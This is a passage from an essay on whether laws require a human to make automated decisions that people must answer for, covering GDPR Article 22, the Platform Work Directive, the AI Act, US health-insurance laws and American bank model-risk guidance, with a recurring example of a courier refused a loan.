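The ruling didn't ban credit scores. An agency can still rely on an exception, though the one for contracts may be hard to use because the agency usually has no loan contract with the applicant. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether a German statute on scoring was a valid authorisation. The Court also didn't define "draws strongly". A lender that weighs the score against income and payment history may fall outside the ruling, and an agency could ask its clients to promise to do this. Courts would then have to look at what lenders do with low scores in practice. The same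 score could therefore be a decision or mere information, depending on how the bank that buys it uses it.

The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Some lawyers had read the word "right" to mean that an organisation could automate decisions until somebody objected.

### Automating lawfully and still having to answer

German regulators have since punished companies that automated a decision and then failed to answer for it. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over an online application for a credit card. The bank's algorithm had turned down a customer with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms and would not say what had counted against him. The commissioner reasoned that he could not properly contest the refusal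 without knowing this. Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 in a similar case. Neither company paid because it had left the decision to a machine. The fines were for failing to answer the customers. (What such an explanation must contain is a separate question, which the Court of Justice took up in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.)

Both companies were accountable in Bovens's full sense, although no human had made the original decisions.

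A defender of the strong reading could reply that human intervention amounts to a human decision on request. If the courier asks for it, an officer with the authority to approve the loan has to look at her case, and a human then decides. But this is true only for applicants who ask. Many won't, perhaps because they assume the score was right or have already gone to another bank. Their automated refusals remain lawful, even though on the strong reading the bank would have wronged them too.

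Article 22 therefore better fits a demanding version of the middle reading, because the reviewer must be able to deal with the courier's particular case. But the GDPR is closer to the weak reading, with a human on call, in that the bank doesn't have to name anyone in advance and the legal duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use the data.

### What the article is for

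Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, which would be a strange scope if its purpose were accountability. A loan officer who refuses the courier, whether after a careful review or on a whim, has no duty to her under the article. A bank that makes its human review meaningful takes its decisions outside Article 22, so the article no longer requires it to let applicants contest them. Other laws may still protect the courier.

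The drafting history shows several purposes for the limit on solely automated decisions. The idea comes from a French statute of 1978, under which no court could base a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and private companies could use such a profile, provided it was not the sole basis for their decision. When the European Commission proposed a similar rule for the whole Community in 1990, it explained that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, and that institutions should not judge them only by their "data shadow". Two years later it added that a decision-maker may give a computer's result too much weight and abdicate responsibility, because the result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character".

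The rule became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Its contract exception applied if the person got what they had asked for, or if there were safeguards, such as a chance to give their point of view. The GDPR added the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The law thus became more specific about how people could challenge automated decisions, while still allowing organisations to make them.

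Meg Leta Jones's *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017) attributes the European approach to a concern for dignity, on the view that deciding about people wholly by machine fails to treat them as human beings. This would explain why Article 22 applies to accurate models as well as bad ones, but it is harder to reconcile with the exceptions. Perhaps people can waive their own dignity by consenting, but it would be odd if their dignity also gave way whenever a bank needed automation to process its contracts.

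Recital 71 addresses error by calling for sound statistical methods, correction of the causes of inaccuracy, and measures against discrimination. But if accuracy were all that mattered, the law should prefer whichever decider made fewer mistakes. The legal scholar Aziz Huq reached roughly this conclusion in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which found the case for such a right weak and suggested a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

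Accountability to the affected person best explains the safeguards, and it can reasonably explain why Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions. Lawmakers could assume that someone refused by a human already had a person to argue with, as Goetze's loan applicant did. Automation removes that person, so Article 22 provides one. The assumption is generous to banks, whose staff have often refused loans without giving reasons. The article also only partly addresses the Commission's 1992 worry, because an official who reads the whole file and then defers to the computer is probably involved enough to take the decision outside its scope.

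### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. Its version began by allowing organisations to base a significant decision solely on automated processing, but only if one of the same three exceptions applied. It also changed the contract exception, which would cover automated decisions even if a human could make them instead, according to the law firm Philip Lee. The proposal would keep the safeguards.

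AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected that the proposal would turn the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. I think both overstate how much the proposed opening words would change the substance, since "may only where" still forbids everything outside the list. But courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly, and they might read the conditions of a permission less strictly.

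The change to the contract exception matters more. Under the Working Party's reading, a bank has to consider whether it could use a less intrusive method, such as having a loan officer decide. Under the Commission's version, the fact that a loan officer could decide would no longer count against automation. Almost any lender could then automate its refusals, as long as it let applicants challenge them.

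In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026), they examined whether the package would simplify compliance and whether it protected people's rights. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they opposed a narrower definition of personal data. The narrower definition matters for Article 22 because a scoring company that knew applicants only by a code number might have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it.

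In late February, the member states began work in the Council of the EU on a first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed it because the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone, and in March EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present". The belief that the Council dropped the change probably comes from these two EDRi texts.

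But the change to Article 22 came back in a milder form in the Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The draft appears to restore the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, along with the three exceptions and the safeguards. Yet its recital 38 keeps the Commission's main point, that a bank may automate a contract decision even though a human could make it. The bank should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but it no longer has to compare them with a decision by a loan officer. Earlier that month, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the draft's simplification measures without including Article 22, which suggests that the Council's presidency saw the amendment as a clarification.

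The member states agreed their final mandate, document 14756/26, on 21 October. White's summary covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reports but not Article 22, so it doesn't show whether the June wording survived. The February draft isn't a safe basis for assuming that the Council has left the article unchanged.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Talks between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and electronic privacy in its *Ranking*. Until the institutions agree, the 2016 version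 of Article 22 remains the law.

### The United Kingdom's replacement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A writes the regulators' test into the statute. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on significant automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, but the general ban no longer applies to most other decisions. A British bank with an ordinary lawful basis for using the courier's data can automate its refusal of the courier without showing that automation is necessary for the contract or getting her explicit consent.

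In return, Article 22C requires the bank to tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties closely resemble the European safeguards, but the bank no longer has to justify automating the decision first.

| Rules | Starting point | Can a bank automate the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Ban with three exceptions | Yes, if it is necessary for the contract, read narrowly, or another exception applies |
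| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permission on three conditions | Yes, for a contract, even if a human could decide |
| Council of the EU draft, June 2026 | Apparently a ban with three exceptions | Yes, for a contract, even if a human could decide |
| UK law since February 2026 | Permission, with restrictions for sensitive data | Yes, on an ordinary lawful basis |

In every row of the table, the courier can ask for a human to intervene and contest the refusal. The British reform therefore drops most of what the strong reading would require but keeps the bank's duty to answer.

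A bank owes the courier none of the Article 22C safeguards if a human was meaningfully involved in its decision. Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations that specify when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. Those regulations could stop banks from passing off a thirty-second glance as a review, or they could count the glance as meaningful involvement, in which case the courier would lose her right under these articles to have anyone look again.

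## Other laws that require a human decision

The test in Article 22 of the GDPR is whether a human was meaningfully involved, but the article doesn't specify that person's role. Other laws are more specific. Some require a human to make the decision, and some require a human to approve what another person or a system prepared. Others give the affected person a right to human review, or require a human to oversee the system but not to examine every case. Only a duty to make the decision matches the strong reading of the accountability criterion.

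### A human must decide

Suppose the courier gets most of her parcels through a delivery app, and the app's fraud software flags her account. Article 10(5) of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), forbids the app to lock her out automatically. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equal harm, "shall be taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exceptions for consent or for decisions necessary for a contract. A platform that wants to block a driver within seconds of an assault report therefore has to keep staff on duty at night.

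The rule covers more than dismissal, since restricting an account includes limiting access to assignments, according to the directive's preamble. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court against a Deliveroo system that gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A similar system might now need a human to decide each reduction in a rider's access. But platforms may still allocate jobs automatically, and it will be hard to tell when a low-rated rider is offered so little work that it counts as a restriction.

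The directive also doesn't define when a decision counts as taken by a human. Staff who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so, but Article 10(5) doesn't expressly extend these requirements to the person who decides on a suspension. A court would probably not accept a single click as a human decision, just as the Amsterdam judges found Uber's reviews insufficient, but it would have to devise the test itself.

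A separate article, Article 11, sets out the duty to answer. The courier can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person who has the necessary competence and authority. If the platform suspends her, it must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and if she asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. The person who suspended her does not have to do any of this, so the directive requires a human to decide and a human to answer but allows them to be different people.

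Some workers are entitled to a human decision under Article 10(5) but not to reasons under Article 11. Article 11 excludes "business users", broadly those who trade with consumers through the platform on their own account, because a 2019 regulation already has its own rules on giving them reasons.

Data protection authorities enforce these articles and can impose the GDPR's highest fines, up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential material.

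Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). A directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't invoke it against a private company until her country has implemented it, so couriers in most of the EU still depend on older law. Penalties under that law can be large. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

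Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120, called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has restricted how health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Insurers may use software to approve care, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may "deny, delay, or modify" it on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

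Much of this was already law. A part of the same code section that predates concerns about AI reserved such denials for competent clinicians. It also requires the insurer to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial, so the doctor can call that person and dispute it. This comes closer to the accountability criterion than anything in the Platform Work Directive. The patient can also seek an independent medical review, and the state regulator can inspect the software.

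Several other states have followed, with wording that differs in important ways.

- **Arizona**, since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial personally and to exercise independent medical judgement.
- **Nebraska**, since January 2026, forbids insurers to make an algorithm the "sole basis" of a denial. An insurer could comply by adding one small human consideration to the algorithm's output.
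- **Texas**, since September 2025, bars automated systems from making an adverse decision even in part.

State insurance laws mostly don't apply to employers that fund their own health plans, so many American workers have none of these protections. A clinician's signature may also offer little protection if she signs denials in bulk.

Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, states that AI can support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals are not binding by themselves. The Act's binding provisions classify AI that helps courts research facts and law, or apply the law to facts, as high-risk. They impose duties on its makers and users but contain no general ban on automated judgment. An Italian law that took effect in October 2025 goes further by reserving for magistrates every decision on the interpretation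 of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence, and the measures to adopt.

Judges do answer to outsiders, though in a limited way. Unlike most jurors, they usually give written reasons, and a losing party can ask a higher court to overturn the result. But judicial independence protects them from personal punishment for an honest mistake. If a judge gives inadequate reasons, the consequence is normally a new judgment, and a court could in principle overturn an automated system's judgments too.

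### A human must approve

An American lawyer may file a brief that somebody else wrote, but Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign it. By submitting it, she certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the legal arguments are tenable, the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and the purpose is proper. The rule doesn't mention AI, but the lawyer who signs is responsible for the brief whether a trainee, another firm or a language model drafted it.

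The opposing side can challenge the filing, and the court can demand an explanation and impose sanctions, as it has on lawyers who filed citations that a chatbot invented. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 explained that the rule makes litigants "stop-and-think" before they make a claim. Bovens and the social psychologists describe the same care in advance, and the rule is meant to produce it by making a named person responsible for a document before anyone has questioned it.

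Rule 11 doesn't depend on a lawyer's professional skill, because someone who goes to court without a lawyer must sign her own papers and make the same certification, even if she knows no law. In both cases, the signature gives the court a person it can question. The rule therefore fits a demanding version of the middle reading, in which a named human must have checked enough to defend the document but need not have written it.

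The AI Act contains a stricter approval rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so neither the severity of the consequences nor the need for accountability easily explains the exemption.

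### A human must review on request

Since 20 November 2026, lenders in the EU have had a further duty to consumers who apply for loans. Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives applicants a right to human intervention if the lender's assessment of whether they can repay "involves the use of automated processing". This right allows them to obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, to give their point of view, and to request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

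The word "involves" means that the applicant keeps these rights even if a loan officer at the bank meaningfully weighs the computer's score, which closes a gap in Article 22. If the bank rejects her, it must tell her without delay and, if the assessment was automated, explain her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. This partly helps applicants who would otherwise assume that the score was right.

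The directive probably doesn't help the courier, because it protects people who borrow for purposes outside their trade and she wants the loan to replace a work van. If she were borrowing for a new kitchen, she could use all these rights with the same income and the same bank.

Even for a kitchen loan, Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications. The reviewer can correct a mistaken reading of quiet winter months, but must follow the same rule as the software, which lets a lender grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay.

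Implementation of this directive has been smoother than that of the Platform Work Directive, but it is incomplete. The new framework took effect across the EU on 20 November, according to Χαλδούπης's Greek consumer guide, *Ενισχυμένη προστασία καταναλωτών στα δάνεια* (2026). Austria implemented it through a new consumer credit act, as described in *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) by Handelsverband, the country's retail association. Spain was late, and in the autumn the Commission gave it two months to adapt its rules, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

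In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, a treaty that takes the same approach to platform work. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, its rules on automated management let a worker ask for a written explanation of a significant adverse decision. If the platform withholds her pay or suspends, deactivates or dismisses her, she can also ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement". The convention binds only countries that have ratified it, and only once it has entered into force.

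The convention and the Platform Work Directive treat the same event differently. If an app in a country that follows only the convention suspends the courier automatically on Friday evening, the suspension can stand until a human reviews it, and she may lose a weekend's income even if the software was wrong. Under the directive, a human has to review the case before she loses anything. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. A later review gives such workers an answer, but a human decision beforehand might have spared them the loss. That benefit comes from preventing the error, so it would exist even if the worker had no right to an explanation.

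### A human must oversee the system

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or help judges. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

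Apart from the rule on biometric matches, Article 14 doesn't require a human to make or approve any particular decision. A bank could let its credit model refuse the courier while a trained employee who never sees the application monitors error rates and checks a sample of files. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation from the deployer when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision with legal or similarly significant adverse effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to come from the overseer.

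None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to cover most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on 29 June that the Council had then given final approval. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and tools for judges, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. This package is separate from the Digital Omnibus proposal to rewrite Article 22.

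Legal scholars have criticised oversight rules for assuming that a person improves a system just by being there. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they assign a human to do something an algorithm does badly, without considering that the combination may have problems neither has alone. Their paper, *Humans in the Loop*, recommends regulating the whole human-machine system and treats the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. The final Article 14 addresses some of this criticism through its requirements for interface design and training, but it is hard to know how much until organisations have to comply.

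### Whether a decision needs a mental process

All these rules assume that a machine can produce a decision, which a human must then replace, approve or check. An Australian court doubted that assumption in a case about a tax debt. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer called Pintarich a letter stating that a lump sum of about A$839,000, paid by the end of January, would settle his debt, including the interest. He paid on time, but the office then told him that he still owed interest because it had never decided to waive it.

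An official had entered some details into a computer, which generated the letter from a template, and he had not checked the text before it went out. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges of the Full Federal Court held that the letter contained no decision about the interest. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that nobody had reached the conclusion stated in the letter.

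Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision can't stay fixed while technology changes how agencies make decisions, some of which now involve no human thought. He was also concerned about fairness to people who receive an official letter and have no way of knowing what anyone was thinking. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

Under the majority's rule, an official outcome doesn't count as a decision unless a human mind is behind it. The rule released the tax office from its own letter, even though it seems to favour human deciders. It could also weaken judicial review, because Australian courts can review many official acts under statute only if they are "decisions". An agency that automated a process completely might then argue that there was nothing to review, which would leave the affected person less able to hold it to account.

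The Court of Justice of the European Union took the opposite course in the SCHUFA case, treating a computed score as a decision so that somebody would have to answer for it. Some Australian statutes reach a similar result through a legal fiction. Australia's social security law, for example, lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions and treats each decision as that official's own. The official is therefore accountable for a benefit refusal even without having considered it.

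### The reasons lawmakers give

Crootof and colleagues list the roles that a law may give a human in an automated process. The human might correct errors or bias, keep things running when the system fails, slow the process down, supply a justification, respect the dignity of the affected person, or be someone to hold accountable. What they call a "warm body" role merely keeps a human in the process. They urge lawmakers to state the intended role, because a person suited to one may be useless in another.

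The measures above give the following reasons, either in their preambles or through the way their rules work.

| Measure | What the human must do | Who may demand an account | Binding in December 2026? | Main reason for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Decide on suspensions and dismissals | Worker, data protection authority, court | Where national law implements it | Severity |
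| California's SB 1120 | Decide on denials of care | Patient, treating doctor, state regulator | Yes | Professional skill |
| AI Act, recital 61 | Decide court cases | Parties, through an appeal | No, a recital isn't binding | Fair trial and the rule of law |
| Federal Rule 11 | Sign court filings | Court, opposing side | Yes | Accountability |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Review loan decisions on request | Applicant, national regulator | Where national law implements it | Fairness and transparency |
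| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversee high-risk systems | Regulators, and affected people under Article 86 | No, from December 2027 | Risks to health, safety and rights |

Accountability to outsiders is the main ground for only one of the six, the lawyer's signature. The preamble to the Platform Work Directive lists accountability as a general aim, alongside transparency, fairness, human oversight and safety, but it cites the "serious impact" of losing an account when it discusses the requirement of a human decider. The text of SB 1120 relies on clinical competence, and its sponsor, State Senator Josh Becker, promoted it as a way to keep algorithms from replacing doctors' judgement. For consumer credit, the European Commission listed the transparency of machine-learning assessments among the concerns behind its proposal.

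Six measures are a small sample. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty government policies in the United States alone that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. Stated reasons can also mislead, since lawmakers may take accountability for granted and record only the other reasons, which they had to argue for. According to the Platform Work Directive's preamble, workers often can't learn the reasons for a decision, discuss it with a human or contest it. These are accountability problems, though the preamble doesn't call them that.

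The directive's operative rules are better evidence, because they require platforms to explain more decisions than they reserve for humans. If a worker asks, a platform must explain any decision that an automated system made or supported. It must also give her written reasons if it refuses to pay her for a job. But the directive requires a human to decide only suspensions, dismissals and decisions that do equivalent harm, so software may refuse to pay for a single delivery as long as the platform can justify the refusal. If the lawmakers had followed the strong reading, they would have required a human to make every decision that a platform must justify to the worker.

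The gravest decisions are often the ones for which people most deserve a proper answer, so a defender of the strong reading could reply that severity and accountability single out the same cases. But the courier can demand reasons for both the unpaid delivery and the suspension, and only the difference in harm to her explains why the directive treats them differently.

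## Bank model rules, which hold people to account without reserving each decision

American bank regulators' guidance on model risk, in both its old and current versions, expects banks to put people in charge of building, testing, criticising and monitoring their models. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Neither version requires a human to make or approve every decision that a model helps to produce, though many people believe that regulators require this. Once the people responsible have accepted a credit model, the bank can use it to refuse the courier and thousands of other applicants without anyone opening their files.

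### What the guidance expects of a bank

When people refer to bank model guidance, they usually mean SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* recounts that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a severe downturn, and that too few independent people had questioned those models. SR 11-7 described how a bank should examine a model's design, compare its predictions with what happened and continue to monitor it in use.

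On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main checks but ties their rigour to a model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. A model that scores every small-business borrower is clearly material. A bank might do little more than list a model that predicts queues at branches and check occasionally that nobody has started using it for something important.

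A material model needs "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence and standing to get the model changed. Suppose a reviewer at the courier's bank notices that the credit model treats any month without income as a lost job. If the head of lending can launch the model anyway because spring is the busy season for van loans, the review isn't effective challenge. The guidance describes effective challenge as the work of individuals, so it expects people to judge the model, but not the courier.

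Validation, the formal test of whether a model performs as expected, begins with a review of its conceptual soundness, which covers the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. For a simple scorecard, reviewers can argue from theory that people with heavy debts default more often. Theory is less helpful for a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of inputs, and here the guidance accepts interpretability measures, which estimate how far each input influences the output, or benchmarking against other models. A bank can therefore validate a model that nobody can explain from theory. Benchmarking may show that the model ranks borrowers better than the old scorecard, but that result is not a reason for refusing the courier.

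The next step is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. Monitoring continues after launch because customers and markets change. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider further analysis. A model trained on salaried employees could be accurate for them but badly wrong for self-employed couriers.

The guidance also recommends that banks identify who is responsible for developing, validating and monitoring a model, and watch for conflicts of interest between those who build it and those who test it. A bank that buys a model from a vendor should still understand its design, data and performance, even though the vendor may withhold the code. The American guidance thus leaves it to the bank to find out enough about a score to rely on it, whereas the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case placed duties on the agency that calculated the score.

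### Sixty defaults where the model predicted forty

As an example of outcomes analysis, suppose the bank made 1,000 loans, and its model gave each borrower a 4 per cent chance of defaulting within a year. The bank would expect 40 defaults, but 60 borrowers defaulted, a rate of 6 per cent.

Some of the difference could be luck. If the borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is the square root of 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 6.2. The 60 defaults are therefore about 3.2 standard deviations above the predicted 40. If the model were correct, only one or two in a thousand such portfolios would have 60 or more defaults, so the bank has good reason to suspect the model.

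The developers may reply that the borrowers were not independent. A jump in fuel prices could push many couriers into default together. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two borrowers' defaults would raise the standard deviation to about 20.5, and 60 defaults would then not be unusual. A reviewer shouldn't accept this reply just because it would explain the extra defaults. She could check whether other lenders saw a similar rise, or whether the extra defaults came mostly from one group, such as the newly self-employed.

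The team responsible for the model would explain the gap to the reviewers, and both would report to the managers who can act on it. Those managers might recalibrate the model, add a manual adjustment (an "overlay"), restrict its use or have it rebuilt. This is internal accountability in Keohane's sense. It becomes external when a bank examiner, who inspects the bank for its regulator, asks who noticed the 60 defaults, how they explained them and what they did next. None of these people has to explain anything to the borrowers.

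The check also can't reveal whether the model was wrong to refuse the courier, because a bank observes defaults only on loans it has made. The bank could see exactly 40 defaults and still be turning away hundreds of good applicants. It could look for such mistakes by lending to a small random sample of people just below the cut-off, but the guidance doesn't require this. The agencies now define model risk in terms of adverse *financial* consequences, and turning away a good customer costs the bank only a little in lost interest.

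### What may follow a failed check

An examiner can't penalise the bank just for departing from SR 26-2. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. An examiner who discovers that the bank ignored the extra defaults must therefore show that this led to such a violation or practice, not just that the bank missed a validation step.

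The milder response is a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank must correct something. Stronger responses include enforcement orders and fines. The regulators recently revised the standards for both. OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and matters requiring attention, dated 27 August, and the title of the accompanying announcement in OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026) gives the rule's aim as prioritising material financial risks. According to a release reposted in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC may take stronger action against a large or complex bank than it would against a community bank for the same practices.

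The size of the loss therefore matters. If each loan is for $25,000 and the bank loses 60 per cent of it on a default, the 20 extra defaults cost $300,000, which is trivial for a bank with $30 billion in assets. The same error across a million loans would cost $300 million. An examiner who concentrates on material risks might reasonably leave the first case to the bank and pursue the second, even though the model is equally wrong in both.

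Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. Such policies could also weaken accountability, because a bank that expects no criticism for weak model validation has less reason to pay for a strict reviewer.

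The American Banker article argues that the non-binding label probably changes less than it appears to. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks about effective challenge on grounds of safety and soundness. This is plausible, but SR 26-2 explicitly says that banks will not be criticized for non-compliance, which gives their lawyers a much better reply than before.

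### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 also covers less than its title suggests. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with unusually complex or widespread models. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If the courier's bank refused her under a rule of thumb about three months without income, the guidance would not apply to that rule, even though the refusal would harm her just as much as one based on a score.

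The agencies also excluded generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, saying that both are new and changing fast. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC lists no such request among its bulletins up to 2 December or its news releases up to 4 December, so the agencies do not appear to have asked the public any detailed questions yet.

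In the meantime, federal regulators have begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

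On 4 November the OCC issued its own framework for examiners. Following a recent executive order, it calls AI "super intelligence", but the term covers ordinary AI systems. OCC (2026) includes credit decisions among the uses that examiners may review and suggests more direct human oversight where a failure would do more harm. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

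In the framework, "human-in-the-loop" generally means that someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, and "human-on-the-loop" means that someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and the volume of work among the factors that may determine the level of involvement. It does not list the need to justify a decision to an outsider. Under these factors, a bank might require human approval of an agent's loan refusals because a refusal does serious harm, but not simply because the applicant can demand reasons.

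Even this graded approach is optional. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC also disclosed that it had prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it. A footnote mentions this person without naming them, but James Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, so a named official was accountable for the AI-assisted text.

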